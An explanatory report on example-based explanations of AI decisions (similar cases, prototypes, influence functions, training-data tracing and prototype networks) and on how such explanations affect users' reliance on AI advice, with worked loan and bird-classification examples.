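# Explaining AI decisions with prototypes and similar cases, and the effect on users' critical judgment

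## What is an explanation by example, and what is there to check in one?

An example-based explanation justifies an AI system's output by showing one or more related cases, such as a past patient with a similar scan or a borrower with a similar credit history. It belongs to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to their users. The main alternative is a feature-based explanation, which marks the parts of the input that counted for or against the decision, as a heatmap does on a photograph. Developers of both kinds usually hope that a person who sees why the system gave an answer will notice when the answer is wrong.

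A loan application shows how the styles differ. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes the web demonstration of a toolkit of explanation methods that IBM Research released in 2019. The demonstration uses records of real applications for home equity credit. Its explanation by example is a table that places one applicant, whom it calls Robert, beside three past customers "similar to Robert". These customers, named James, Danielle and Franklin, all defaulted. The table lists 18 facts from each credit file and gives each past customer a similarity score.

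For the other styles, the AI Explainability 360 tutorial trains separate models on the same data. One is a rule that predicts trouble if the applicant's external risk estimate (a summary score, where higher is better) is 75 or less and the applicant has at most 17 satisfactory accounts, or if the estimate is 72 or less and the applicant has more than 17. Another adds up weighted features, and its weights serve as importance scores: 0.68 for having gone at least a month without a new credit inquiry, 0.65 for the risk estimate, and -0.55 for the share of available revolving credit already in use.

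Neither of these is the model behind Robert's table, so neither explains his case, but comparing them with the table is still useful. The rule would pass Robert, whose risk estimate is 78, and fail James (71), Danielle (72) and Franklin (69), who all have more than 17 satisfactory accounts. A loan officer with only the table would see that Robert resembles three defaulters, but not that the rule separates him from them. The rule gets about 70% of unseen applicants right, so it could be wrong here, but the disagreement suggests that cases presented as similar can differ in a way that matters to the decision.

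### Kinds of example

A nearest neighbour is the stored case most similar to the current one under a chosen measure of similarity. A prototype is a case, or part of a case, that represents a whole class, as a textbook photograph of melanoma does. A later section covers how a system picks either one, a technical choice with large consequences.

Other examples work by contrast. A system can show a real case from a rival class, such as an applicant much like Robert who repaid, or a counterfactual, which is a slightly changed version of the current case that gets a different outcome. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a survey, a customer's predicted default disappears when the credit score goes from 748 to 749 and nothing else changes. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) instead uses "counterfactual" for the closest real case for which the model predicts a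 different outcome. It is better to distinguish the two, because a real borrower from the rival class has a history that someone can look up, while an invented borrower has only the model's prediction.

Sources also define "similar" differently. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for lay users, defines a similar example as one that shares features with the current case, whether or not the prediction is the same. Its typical example shares the prediction but may look quite different. The tutorial's method for Robert's table requires an example both to resemble the case and to have the same class label.

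Explaining decisions by past cases is older than the neural networks it is now used with. In case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza surveyed in 1994, a program solves a new problem by retrieving a similar old one and adapting its solution. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), a thesis, credits explanation by similar case to that survey. By then, psychologists had spent two decades studying the idea that people sort things by similarity. Eleanor Rosch found in the 1970s that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others (a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is), and Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978 that people classify a new thing by comparing it with individual examples they remember. This parallel is part of the appeal of showing cases, but it does not establish that people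 reason well from cases a computer has picked for them.

The tutorial's approach also differs from older case-based reasoning, in which the retrieved case produces the answer. For Robert, a neural network produces the answer, and a second program then searches for matching borrowers.

### Four claims in one shown case

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* gives explanation by example roughly this form: X is similar to Y, Y led to Z, so X will lead to Z. Anyone who explains a model's decision this way is committed to four claims. The division into four is this report's own analysis.

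1. The shown case resembles the current one in ways that matter to the outcome.
2. Its recorded outcome was right.
3. It is typical, in that most cases like it ended the same way.
4. The model's decision rests on the resemblance.

A user can check the first claim in part. The loan officer can compare the columns and see that Robert and James match exactly on nine of the 18 entries, including 33 satisfactory accounts each. But the table doesn't show which entries ought to count. The demonstration highlights the values that match Robert's and leaves the seven-point gap in the risk estimate unmarked. The similarity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are not much help. James gets 0.690, Danielle 0.114 and Franklin 0.108, although Franklin has more exact matches with Robert than Danielle has. An officer who knows from experience what makes a loan fail can overrule the scores, but a novice has little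 else to rely on. Photographs are easier to check because anyone can compare two moles by eye, but a lay person may compare the colour when a dermatologist would look at the border.

To check the second claim, the officer needs information that isn't in the display. In the credit data, a "bad" outcome means that the borrower was at least 90 days late at least once in the first 24 months. Someone who fell three months behind and then paid everything back has the same label as someone who never paid again. The officer could find out which happened if they had the borrower's file and enough time. Some displays make this harder by showing the model's prediction for the old case instead of the true label (the correct answer on record). *EUCA* describes showing similar examples with their predictions, and an officer who mistakes such a prediction for a fact is using one of the system's predictions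 to support another.

The officer can't check the third claim from a table like Robert's. The method searches only among people with the same label, so the officer would see three defaulters whether most applicants like Robert defaulted or only a few did. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes the intended use, in which an officer gains confidence in the approval of an applicant called Alice by looking at similar people who were also approved. But an officer will find similar approved people for a great many applicants, including bad ones. Counting the outcomes among the 50 nearest cases would test the claim directly.

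The fourth claim is about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the decision. Users can't test this claim by looking at the cases, because faithfulness depends on how the engineers built the system, and systems built differently can look identical on the screen. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* notes that most methods select prototypes without relying on the model at all, while some models use prototypes to reach their decisions.

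People may not notice which claims they have left unchecked. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a small neural network trained on the same credit data. The participants mostly read correctly what an explanation stated. When they wanted information it did not contain, they often made up an assumption about how the explanation worked and answered from that. Giving them more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistake. In a second study with 316 people, a chatbot that spelled out what the explanation could not support, and then supplied a suitable one, helped participants recognise unsupported inferences. Both studies used importance scores, counterfactuals and curves showing how a prediction changes with one feature, so the result applies to explanations by similar cases only by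 analogy. The analogy seems good, since someone shown three similar borrowers who all defaulted could easily conclude that people like Robert default.

### Counting good and bad reliance

Whether this matters in practice depends on what people do with the AI's advice. Overreliance is accepting advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both, which requires following a recommendation if and only if it is correct (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025).

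Simple counts of agreement measure this badly. Suppose an officer approves a loan that the AI also recommended, and the borrower defaults. The recommendation may have persuaded the officer, or the officer may have been about to approve the loan anyway. To distinguish these cases, researchers use the judge-advisor system, a design from older work on human advice. The participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice with or without an explanation, and then answers again. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used this kind of sequence. A drawback is that participants have already committed to an answer when they see the advice, unlike an officer who sees the AI's score first.

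Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) built two measures on this design in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Both exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI.

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the number of cases in which the user switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, divided by all cases in which the user was first wrong and the AI right.
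- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the number of cases in which the user kept a right answer against wrong advice, divided by all cases in which the user was first right and the AI wrong.

RAIR and RSR each run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both. A low RAIR means underreliance, while a low RSR means the most troubling sort of overreliance, where the person had the right answer and gave it up. The older definition of overreliance also counts cases in which the user and the AI made the same error, so figures from different studies are not always comparable.

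A small calculation shows the reason to keep two numbers. In a hypothetical set of 40 cases, each with two possible answers, the user's first answer is wrong and the AI's is right in 20, and the reverse is true in the other 20. The AI then gives an explanation that makes it more persuasive.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 40% | 50% |
| Right final answers where the AI was right | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
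| RSR | 90% | 80% |
| Right final answers where the AI was wrong | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right final answers in all | 26 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Switches to the AI's answer | 10 | 14 |

Accuracy is unchanged because the user has gained two correct answers and lost two, but the user now follows wrong advice four times instead of twice. A study would show no effect if it reported only accuracy, and a success if it reported only RAIR.

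The effect on accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right when it and the person disagree. If the AI were right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, the same shift in the two percentages would gain three correct answers and lose one. Simply deferring to the AI raises accuracy when the AI is usually the one who is right, so a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that people have learned to tell good advice from bad.

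Schemmer and colleagues used the measures in a study of 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was a support vector machine, a small non-neural classifier, and the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced its prediction. By design, half of its answers in the experiment were wrong. With highlighting, RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant result (p = 0.05). RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference well within chance. Feature-based explanations therefore made people somewhat more willing to accept good advice, with no detectable loss of resistance to bad advice. They did not produce complementary performance, in which person and AI together are more accurate than either alone.

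*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). Explanations moved people towards the AI's answer, with no measurable difference between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against concluding from the gain that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

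Asking people how much they rely on a system can't replace observing what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between stated reliance and actually following the AI's advice in a fact-checking experiment, so stated reliance leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

### When checking is worth the effort

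People may accept wrong AI advice even when it comes with an explanation because they choose, not necessarily consciously, to rely on the AI instead of engaging with the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, as an alternative to the common view that people use mental shortcuts and the mere presence of an explanation makes the AI look competent. Engaging means solving the task alone or verifying the AI's answer, which takes time and thought but leads to correct answers. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes verifying easy enough to be worth the effort, but has no effect if reading it takes about as much work as doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute many earlier null results to this.

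The experiments had 731 participants in all and used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the explanation condition, it also drew its path through the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In small 10-by-10 mazes, the drawn path made no difference to overreliance, as the account predicted. It also made no clear difference in 25-by-25 mazes, although the researchers had expected one. In the hardest mazes, which were 50 by 50, it reduced overreliance.

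People overrelied more when the AI gave its path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") than when it drew the path, and no less than when it gave no explanation. When the researchers coloured the drawn path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze also produced less overreliance than a bonus of one cent. In the last study, participants could give up part of a 100-credit reward to get the explanation. They gave up about 17 credits more for it in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for the drawn path than for the written one.

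This is decent evidence that overreliance responds to effort and reward. It is weaker evidence about explanations in general, because an AI's errors are unusually easy to see in a maze. Anybody can see that a path through a wall is wrong, whereas James's credit file proves nothing about Robert. Vasconcelos and colleagues concede that some example-based explanations may give a rough idea of the AI's behaviour without telling the user whether the prediction is true. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, go further and argue that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the prediction, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification under any method.

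Examples may still make an AI's decisions easier to check. A user can compare two pictures at a glance without knowing any statistics, whereas an importance score of 0.65 means little to someone who does not know what it multiplies. If the AI calls a bird a sparrow and offers as evidence a picture of a bird with a different beak, the mismatch can be obvious and give the user reason to question the answer. A past case can also show how things turned out, which is information from outside the current case. Many explanations may lack such outside information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which reanalysed an experiment on judging the sentiment of reviews, found that most of the explanations added almost nothing to what participants could work out without them. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), on the justifications that language models write for their answers, concludes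 that making errors easier to spot requires outside information suited to the subject.

Examples save less time with records than with pictures. Robert's table has 72 values, and an officer who compares them all may well spend as long as it would take to assess the application from scratch. Users also do not always find examples easier to use. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, cite an earlier study whose participants were more accurate with examples but often called feature-based explanations easier to use.

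## How does a system choose the cases it shows?

An archive may hold thousands of past borrowers, but the loan officer sees only three. A program scores every stored case and shows those with the best scores. The score can measure how much a case resembles the applicant, how typical it is, or how much it mattered in training the model, and these measures can select quite different borrowers. The methods below are for models that make decisions without looking up any cases, unlike models with built-in prototypes.

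### Nearest neighbours and the choice of scale

The simplest method uses only the recorded features. It computes the distance between the current case and each stored case and returns the nearest neighbour. This is usually the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each feature.

Suppose an applicant is 30 years old and earns 50 thousand a year. The archive contains two cases the system could show. The person in case A was 50, earned 52 thousand and repaid the loan, while the person in case B was 31, earned 58 thousand and defaulted.

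| How the program measures | Distance to A (repaid) | Distance to B (defaulted) | Case shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income in thousands, age in years | √(2² + 20²) ≈ 20.1 | √(8² + 1²) ≈ 8.1 | B |
| Income divided by 5, age by 20 | √(0.4² + 1²) ≈ 1.08 | √(1.6² + 0.05²) ≈ 1.60 | A |
| Income in single units, age in years | √(2,000² + 20²) ≈ 2,000 | √(8,000² + 1²) ≈ 8,000 | A |

The officer sees a defaulter under the first measure and a reliable payer under the other two, although neither the applicant nor the archive has changed. The measure in the last row can arise without any decision about weights, if someone simply enters incomes as 50,000 instead of 50. A is nearer whenever a gap of one thousand in income counts for as much as an age gap of more than about 2.6 years. An experienced officer might well have a view on that exchange rate, but the screen does not show the rate. Showing a neighbour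 from each class, which a later section discusses, would at least let the officer see both outcomes.

Developers often divide each feature by its spread in the data so that the units don't affect which cases count as similar. This is better than relying on whatever units the data was recorded in, but it assumes that a typical difference in age matters as much for repayment as a typical difference in income. Even with rescaling, comparing raw features ignores the model, so the nearest borrower is the same however the decision was made. Photographs add another problem because their raw features are pixels, and two pictures of the same bird can be far apart in pixels if the bird is further to the left in one of them.

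### Neighbours in a network's embedding

Both weaknesses are reasons to measure similarity inside the network. An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses internally to represent an input. Training tends to give similar embeddings to inputs that the network treats alike. The program runs the current case and all the stored cases through the network, takes their embeddings from one chosen layer, and returns the stored cases whose embeddings are most similar to that of the current case.

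ExMatchina, an open-source tool that Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues presented in *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), works this way. It reads the activations at a network's last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan an input for local patterns) and compares them by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator divides out the lists' lengths. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

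In *From Confusion to Clarity*, a framework for scoring prototype methods, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) prefer Euclidean distance to cosine similarity. Their reason is that cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors, so two points can lie far apart and still count as identical. In the raw loan data, a 60-year-old who earns 100 thousand would have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with the 30-year-old who earns 50 thousand.

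People preferred ExMatchina's examples to other explanations for three of the four kinds of data tested. Jeyakumar and colleagues trained four small convolutional networks and asked 455 people recruited online which of two explanations was better for a given prediction. When ExMatchina's examples were one of the options, participants chose them 89.6% of the time for photographs, 84.8% for heartbeat recordings and 70.9% for spoken keywords, but only 43.7% for the sentiment of tweets. For tweets, they preferred LIME, a feature-based method that marks words, which they chose 70.4% of the time. Jeyakumar and colleagues report that the nearest tweets could seem unrelated to the one being explained, and that examples will be poor wherever the training data contain nothing similar.

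This study measured preference. It did not test whether the examples were related to the network's decisions or helped anyone spot a wrong one. Casolin and colleagues found that explanations with examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make predictions easier to interpret. ExMatchina also displays real training data, which is a problem if the data come from patients.

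The approach is attractive in practice because it leaves the network unchanged. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) points out that an explanation added afterwards can be used with any neural network and never reduces its accuracy. The paper also distinguishes between systems that draw cases from the whole training set and systems that first reduce it to a few prototypes.

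### Prototypes and criticisms

A system can also choose cases that summarise the whole training set. An auditor who has just received a million loan files wants to know what the files are like in general, and one applicant's nearest neighbours don't show that. *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduces MMD-critic, which picks a small set of real cases, called prototypes, whose distribution is as close as possible to that of all the data. MMD-critic then picks a second set, called criticisms, from the parts of the data that the prototypes represent worst.

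The method needs the data, the number of prototypes and criticisms wanted, and a kernel, which is a function that gives a pair of cases a similarity between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). It measures the mismatch between prototypes and data by the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average similarity among the prototypes − 2 × average similarity between prototypes and data + average similarity among the data

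The middle term lowers MMD² when prototypes lie where the data are dense, and the first term raises it when prototypes duplicate each other. Starting from an empty set, the program repeatedly adds the case that lowers MMD² most until it has the requested number of prototypes.

An invented example shows why Kim and colleagues thought prototypes were not enough. Nine of ten borrowers are salaried and one is self-employed, and similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. One salaried prototype gives MMD² = 1 − 1.8 + 0.82 = 0.02, and two give the same value. One prototype from each group gives 0.5 − 1 + 0.82 = 0.32, which is much worse because a tenth of the data now makes up half of the prototypes. Including the self-employed borrower improves the fit only when there are at least six prototypes. With two or three, the best fit contains only salaried borrowers, so a user would probably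 conclude that all the borrowers had salaries.

Criticisms are meant to correct that impression. For each case, the program computes a witness value, which is the case's average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. The self-employed borrower's value is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1, and a positive value means that the prototypes underrepresent cases like this one. The program favours cases with large positive or negative values, and an extra term keeps the criticisms from all being alike. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports results for the method on aeroplane photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The criticisms included many planes on a white background and planes with unusual shapes. According to the survey, this suggests that most planes in the collection are airliners in the sky, which is useful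 to know because a classifier trained on them might have learned to recognise sky instead of planes.

The original evidence that criticisms help people was thin. Kim and colleagues ran a pilot with three participants, who answered 21 questions each. They assigned a new image to one of two groups after seeing all the images, only the prototypes, the prototypes with criticisms, or a random sample. Users must also choose the kernel and the number of cases with little guidance, and Kim and colleagues listed both choices as open problems. As the example shows, the number of cases alone can determine whether a minority is visible. Unless the kernel uses the model's own representation, the output describes the data, not how the model decides.

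ProtoDash, the method behind Robert's table in the first section, extends MMD-critic by also giving each chosen case a weight. The weights depend on the whole set, so a borrower who adds little to those already chosen can get a low one. This may be why Franklin scored below Danielle despite matching Robert on more entries. The officer would be wrong to read the weights as plain similarity scores, although the display encourages that reading.

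### Training cases that changed the model

Influence functions select cases by their effect on the prediction rather than by resemblance. They estimate how the prediction would have changed if a particular case had not been in the training data. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the idea from statistics to deep learning in 2017. The quantity being estimated is the model's error on the current case after retraining without the training case, minus its error now. A large positive value means that the model does worse without the training case, so that case supported the prediction, while a negative value means that it worked against the prediction.

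Retraining once for every stored case is out of the question for a large network. The influence function estimates the result from the finished model:

influence of z on q ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here q is the current case, z is a training case and L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the error on z changes with small changes in each of the network's parameters. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the total training error, and its inverse is used with ∇L(z) to estimate how the parameters would shift if z were removed. The gradient ∇L(q) then converts that shift into a change in the error on q. The results rank the training cases from most supportive to most harmful.

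*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists several assumptions of the formula that networks usually violate. One is that training stopped at a true minimum of the error, but developers rarely train a network that far. The standard fixes change what the formula estimates. Even the exact answer is unstable, because retraining on the same data in a different random order also changes the predictions. Removing one case at a time can also miss the effect of a group. If the network learned to refuse people like Robert from three nearly identical defaulters, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, and all three will look unimportant.

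### Cases made by changing the input

Counterfactual and semi-factual cases are based on how the model responds to inputs close to the current one. For a counterfactual, the program searches for the smallest change to the input that produces a chosen outcome, such as approval at an income of 54 thousand. A semi-factual shows a change that might have been expected to alter the outcome but doesn't, such as an income of 53 thousand, at which the model would still have refused. Together, the two cases show that the decision changes between 53 and 54 thousand.

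These cases reflect the model's behavior accurately because the program has run the model on them. But the "smallest change", like the "nearest" case, depends on how the measure weighs income against age, so one system could advise an applicant to earn more and another to wait a few years. A generated case may also describe a person who could not exist. One check is to compare it with typical members of its new class. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) does so by selecting prototypes of that class with MMD-critic and measuring each counterfactual's similarity to them.

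### Did the shown case cause the decision?

If the loan model is a network that has learned to refuse everyone who earns less than 55 thousand, it will refuse the applicant who earns 50 thousand. The explanation program searches the archive, finds case B, and reports that a similar borrower defaulted. But B earned 58 thousand, so the network would have approved B. Without B in the archive, the officer would see a different case, but the network would still refuse the applicant. B may have had some small effect on the network during training, along with every other case, but the program chose it only because it resembled the applicant.

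In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) devised three tests that any measure for choosing similar cases should pass. The first tests faithfulness by ranking all the training cases by relevance to an input, once with the trained network and once with a network whose parameters are random. If the two rankings are much the same, the measure does not reflect what the network has learned. The other two test plausibility. The top case should belong to the class the model predicted, because "this is a cat because that dog looked similar" makes no sense. It should also belong to the same subclass as the input. To test this, they merged the original classes at random into two large ones and checked whether the top case for a cat was still a cat when the network had learned only the merged labels.

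The experiments used six datasets of images, text and tables, with logistic regression and small neural networks, and drew 500 test inputs in each of ten repetitions. The percentages are averages over the experiments.

| Measure of relevance | Depends on what the model learned | Top case in predicted class | Top case in same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw features | No | 61.5% | 64.4% |
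| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | Yes | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Yes | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Not on every dataset | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Influence function, normalised | Yes | 77.9% | 65.9% |
| Cosine between gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75.3% |

The choice between Euclidean distance and cosine made almost no difference in the last hidden layer, although Monke and colleagues have a reasonable argument about it. The choice of layer mattered more. On the subclass test, raw features did as well as the last layer, so cases picked without using the model can look as sensible to a user as cases picked with it.

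Influence functions did badly because a few odd training cases had very large gradients. The formula multiplies by the size of the gradient, so it selected the same odd cases for many inputs, whatever their class. Dividing out the size fixed much of the problem. Influence functions may still measure influence correctly, since an outlier may have changed the model more than any ordinary case. But an outlier would confuse a user who wants to know why the model classified a picture as a cat.

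Hanawa and colleagues recommend the last measure in the table, which compares the gradient of the current case with that of each training case by cosine similarity. Because the true label of the current case is unknown, the program computes its gradient with the label the model predicted. For a simple linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that the measure equals the similarity of the inputs multiplied by a term that can be negative only when the predicted label differs from the training case's label. The measure therefore tends to select training cases that share the predicted label, which limits how well the examples can expose errors. When the model misclassifies a dog as a cat, for example, the measure will nearly always select a cat.

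Hanawa and colleagues think an example should come from the class the model predicted, since users who see a mismatch may reject a correct prediction. The opposite view is that a mismatch is a useful warning. When cases were chosen by cosine similarity in the last hidden layer, about one top case in nine came from a class other than the predicted one. If those mismatches are concentrated where the model is wrong, which the tests did not measure, hiding them removes the most useful information an example could offer.

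The randomisation test can show that a measure ignores the model, but a measure that passes may still return cases that had no part in the decision. A more direct solution is to let the cases produce the prediction. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) use a network only to compute embeddings, then predict by a vote among the nearest neighbours in the embedding space. Each neighbour's share in the vote is its share in the prediction, so deleting one can change the answer. The method matched the original network's accuracy and needed only a few training cases to account for a prediction, although accuracy could depend heavily on which layer the embeddings came from. It does not explain why the network placed those cases close together. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) describes an alternative, representer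 points, which keeps the original network and splits its score for a class into a sum with one term per training case.

### Tracing a language model's words to its training text

Most of this work used classifiers with a few thousand or tens of thousands of training cases. A language model is trained on billions of documents, and its output is text instead of a label. Since 2023, some researchers have scaled influence functions up to such models, and others have built search engines that look for exact wording from a model's output in its training data.

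In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied an influence method called TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of its training text. The method compresses the gradient of every training passage to about 65,000 numbers, corrects for curvature and compares only the directions of the gradients, so that passages with huge gradients don't dominate. They then used it to retrieve passages for facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. They checked whether each passage stated the fact, and how much more probable the right answer became if the model took one more training step on that passage.

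BM25, a decades-old search formula that counts shared words and doesn't use the model, was better at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to give the answer. Many of those passages didn't contain the fact but strengthened the model's tendency to produce common names or the type of answer the question calls for. So a user who wants the source of a claim needs different documents from a user who wants to know what made the model produce it. Chang and colleagues found that the gap narrowed as models and training sets grew.

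Their work also shows that a small test can make a method look much better than it is. TRAK, an earlier influence method, scored 0.401 out of 1 when it had to find the right sentence among 300 distractors, but only 0.001 in the full collection of 19.6 million sentences.

According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), researchers test influence estimates on language models mainly by checking whether they predict the outputs of models retrained on random parts of the data, or whether they rank known supporting examples highest. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that recent studies of large language models have found that the estimates correspond only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting data.

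In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a stricter test of influence methods. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentence that had a certain property, such as a particular grammatical construction. If only the first model preferred "there are few cars" to "there are all cars", they could be fairly sure that it had learned the rule from the sentences the second model lacked. An influence method that works should then rank those sentences highly. On average, the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always have the property, and how often they did varied with the phenomenon, the size of the model and the method. The models, which were of the GPT-2 type and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text, were tiny by the standards of 2026.

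A method can be right to select an example that lacks the property in question, because a model can learn a rule from indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Dai and others, in which deleting the most influential sentences that did not show a construction hurt a model more than deleting the same number at random. But a user who sees one of those sentences can't tell whether it is indirect evidence or noise. The choice of method is also open to abuse. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a dishonest person could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data, and argues that any single type of method gives an incomplete view.

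OLMoTrace avoids estimates altogether. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe this tool for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data are public. It covers all 4.6 trillion tokens, in 3.2 billion documents, and takes about 4.5 seconds per response. The speed comes from sorting every position in the training text alphabetically in advance, so that finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The program proceeds as follows:

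1. It finds the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the longest and rarest of them, one for every 20 tokens, or about 23 for a typical response.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each and merges overlapping results.
4. It ranks the documents with BM25 by how many words they share with the user's question and the response.

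A match proves that the model's exact words were in the training data, which is very useful to someone who suspects that a model has reproduced a copyrighted sentence. It doesn't prove that the document led the model to write them, and Liu and colleagues say explicitly that users should not read matches as causes or as supporting evidence. In one of their examples, an OLMo model solved a competition math problem, and its line calculating the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 appears word for word in the training data. Anyone who solved the problem that way could have written the same line, so the match doesn't show whether the model copied the line or worked it out.

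A match also doesn't make a statement true. When the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", OLMoTrace found web pages with the same words, but the user still had to open them and decide whether to believe them. The documents are often only loosely on topic. A language model rated their relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, giving the top document an average of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50. Liu and colleagues' tool offers a starting point for checking, but only where the training data are available, which they are not for many commercial models.

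Finding no match is even weaker evidence of where code came from, because renaming variables, about the easiest way to disguise copied code, can hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the run of identical words. The tool still did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable, but on those longer than 15 it did far worse than a rival method and no longer ranked the true source first.

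## How do prototype networks decide, and do they see likeness as people do?

A prototype network classifies an input by scoring its similarity to prototypes that it learned in training. In the loan example, the search for case B came after the decision. A prototype network instead computes its decision from the similarity scores, so removing a prototype can change the answer. This is strong evidence that the decision depends on the resemblance, but a person may not recognise that resemblance.

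In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained the best-known design, ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network), to identify 200 species of bird. Its prototypes are parts of photographs, such as a head or a wing. The researchers wanted it to reason roughly like a birdwatcher who calls a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of a typical one. Some of the same researchers had earlier built a network with whole images as prototypes, but it needed an extra component to draw them, and the drawings were unrealistic when it was trained on natural photographs.

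### From photograph to species

ProtoPNet takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and proceeds as follows:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with one embedding at each. Each of the 49 embeddings is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers and stands roughly for one patch of the photograph.
2. The program computes the squared Euclidean distance, d², between every patch embedding and every prototype. A prototype is a list of the same length. The bird network has ten per species, or 2,000 in all.
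3. It converts each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite when the distance is zero.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity found anywhere in the photograph. A wing prototype can therefore score highly wherever the wing happens to be.
5. For each species, it multiplies the prototypes' scores by a set of weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total is the answer.

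At the start of training, each species' own prototypes count towards it with a weight of 1, and all other prototypes with a weight of -0.5. A later stage pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues did not want the network to rely much on arguments like "this is species A because it doesn't look like species B".

Suppose there are only two species, each with a head prototype and a wing prototype. All the weights are 1, and the negative weights between species are ignored.

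| Prototype | Squared distance to the best patch | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A, head | 0.1 | log(1.1 / 0.1) ≈ 2.40 |
| A, wing | 1 | log(2 / 1) ≈ 0.69 |
| B, head | 0.5 | log(1.5 / 0.5) ≈ 1.10 |
| B, wing | 0.5 | log(1.5 / 0.5) ≈ 1.10 |

Species A scores about 3.09 and species B about 2.20, so the network answers A. The standard formula for turning such totals into probabilities gives A 71%. But the squared distances add up to 1.1 for A and 1.0 for B, so B's prototypes are slightly closer overall. A wins because the logarithm gives more weight to one very close match than to two moderate ones. The head prototype supplies more than three-quarters of A's total, and without it the network would answer B. A user who saw all four scores could work this out, which most explanations of a neural network don't allow.

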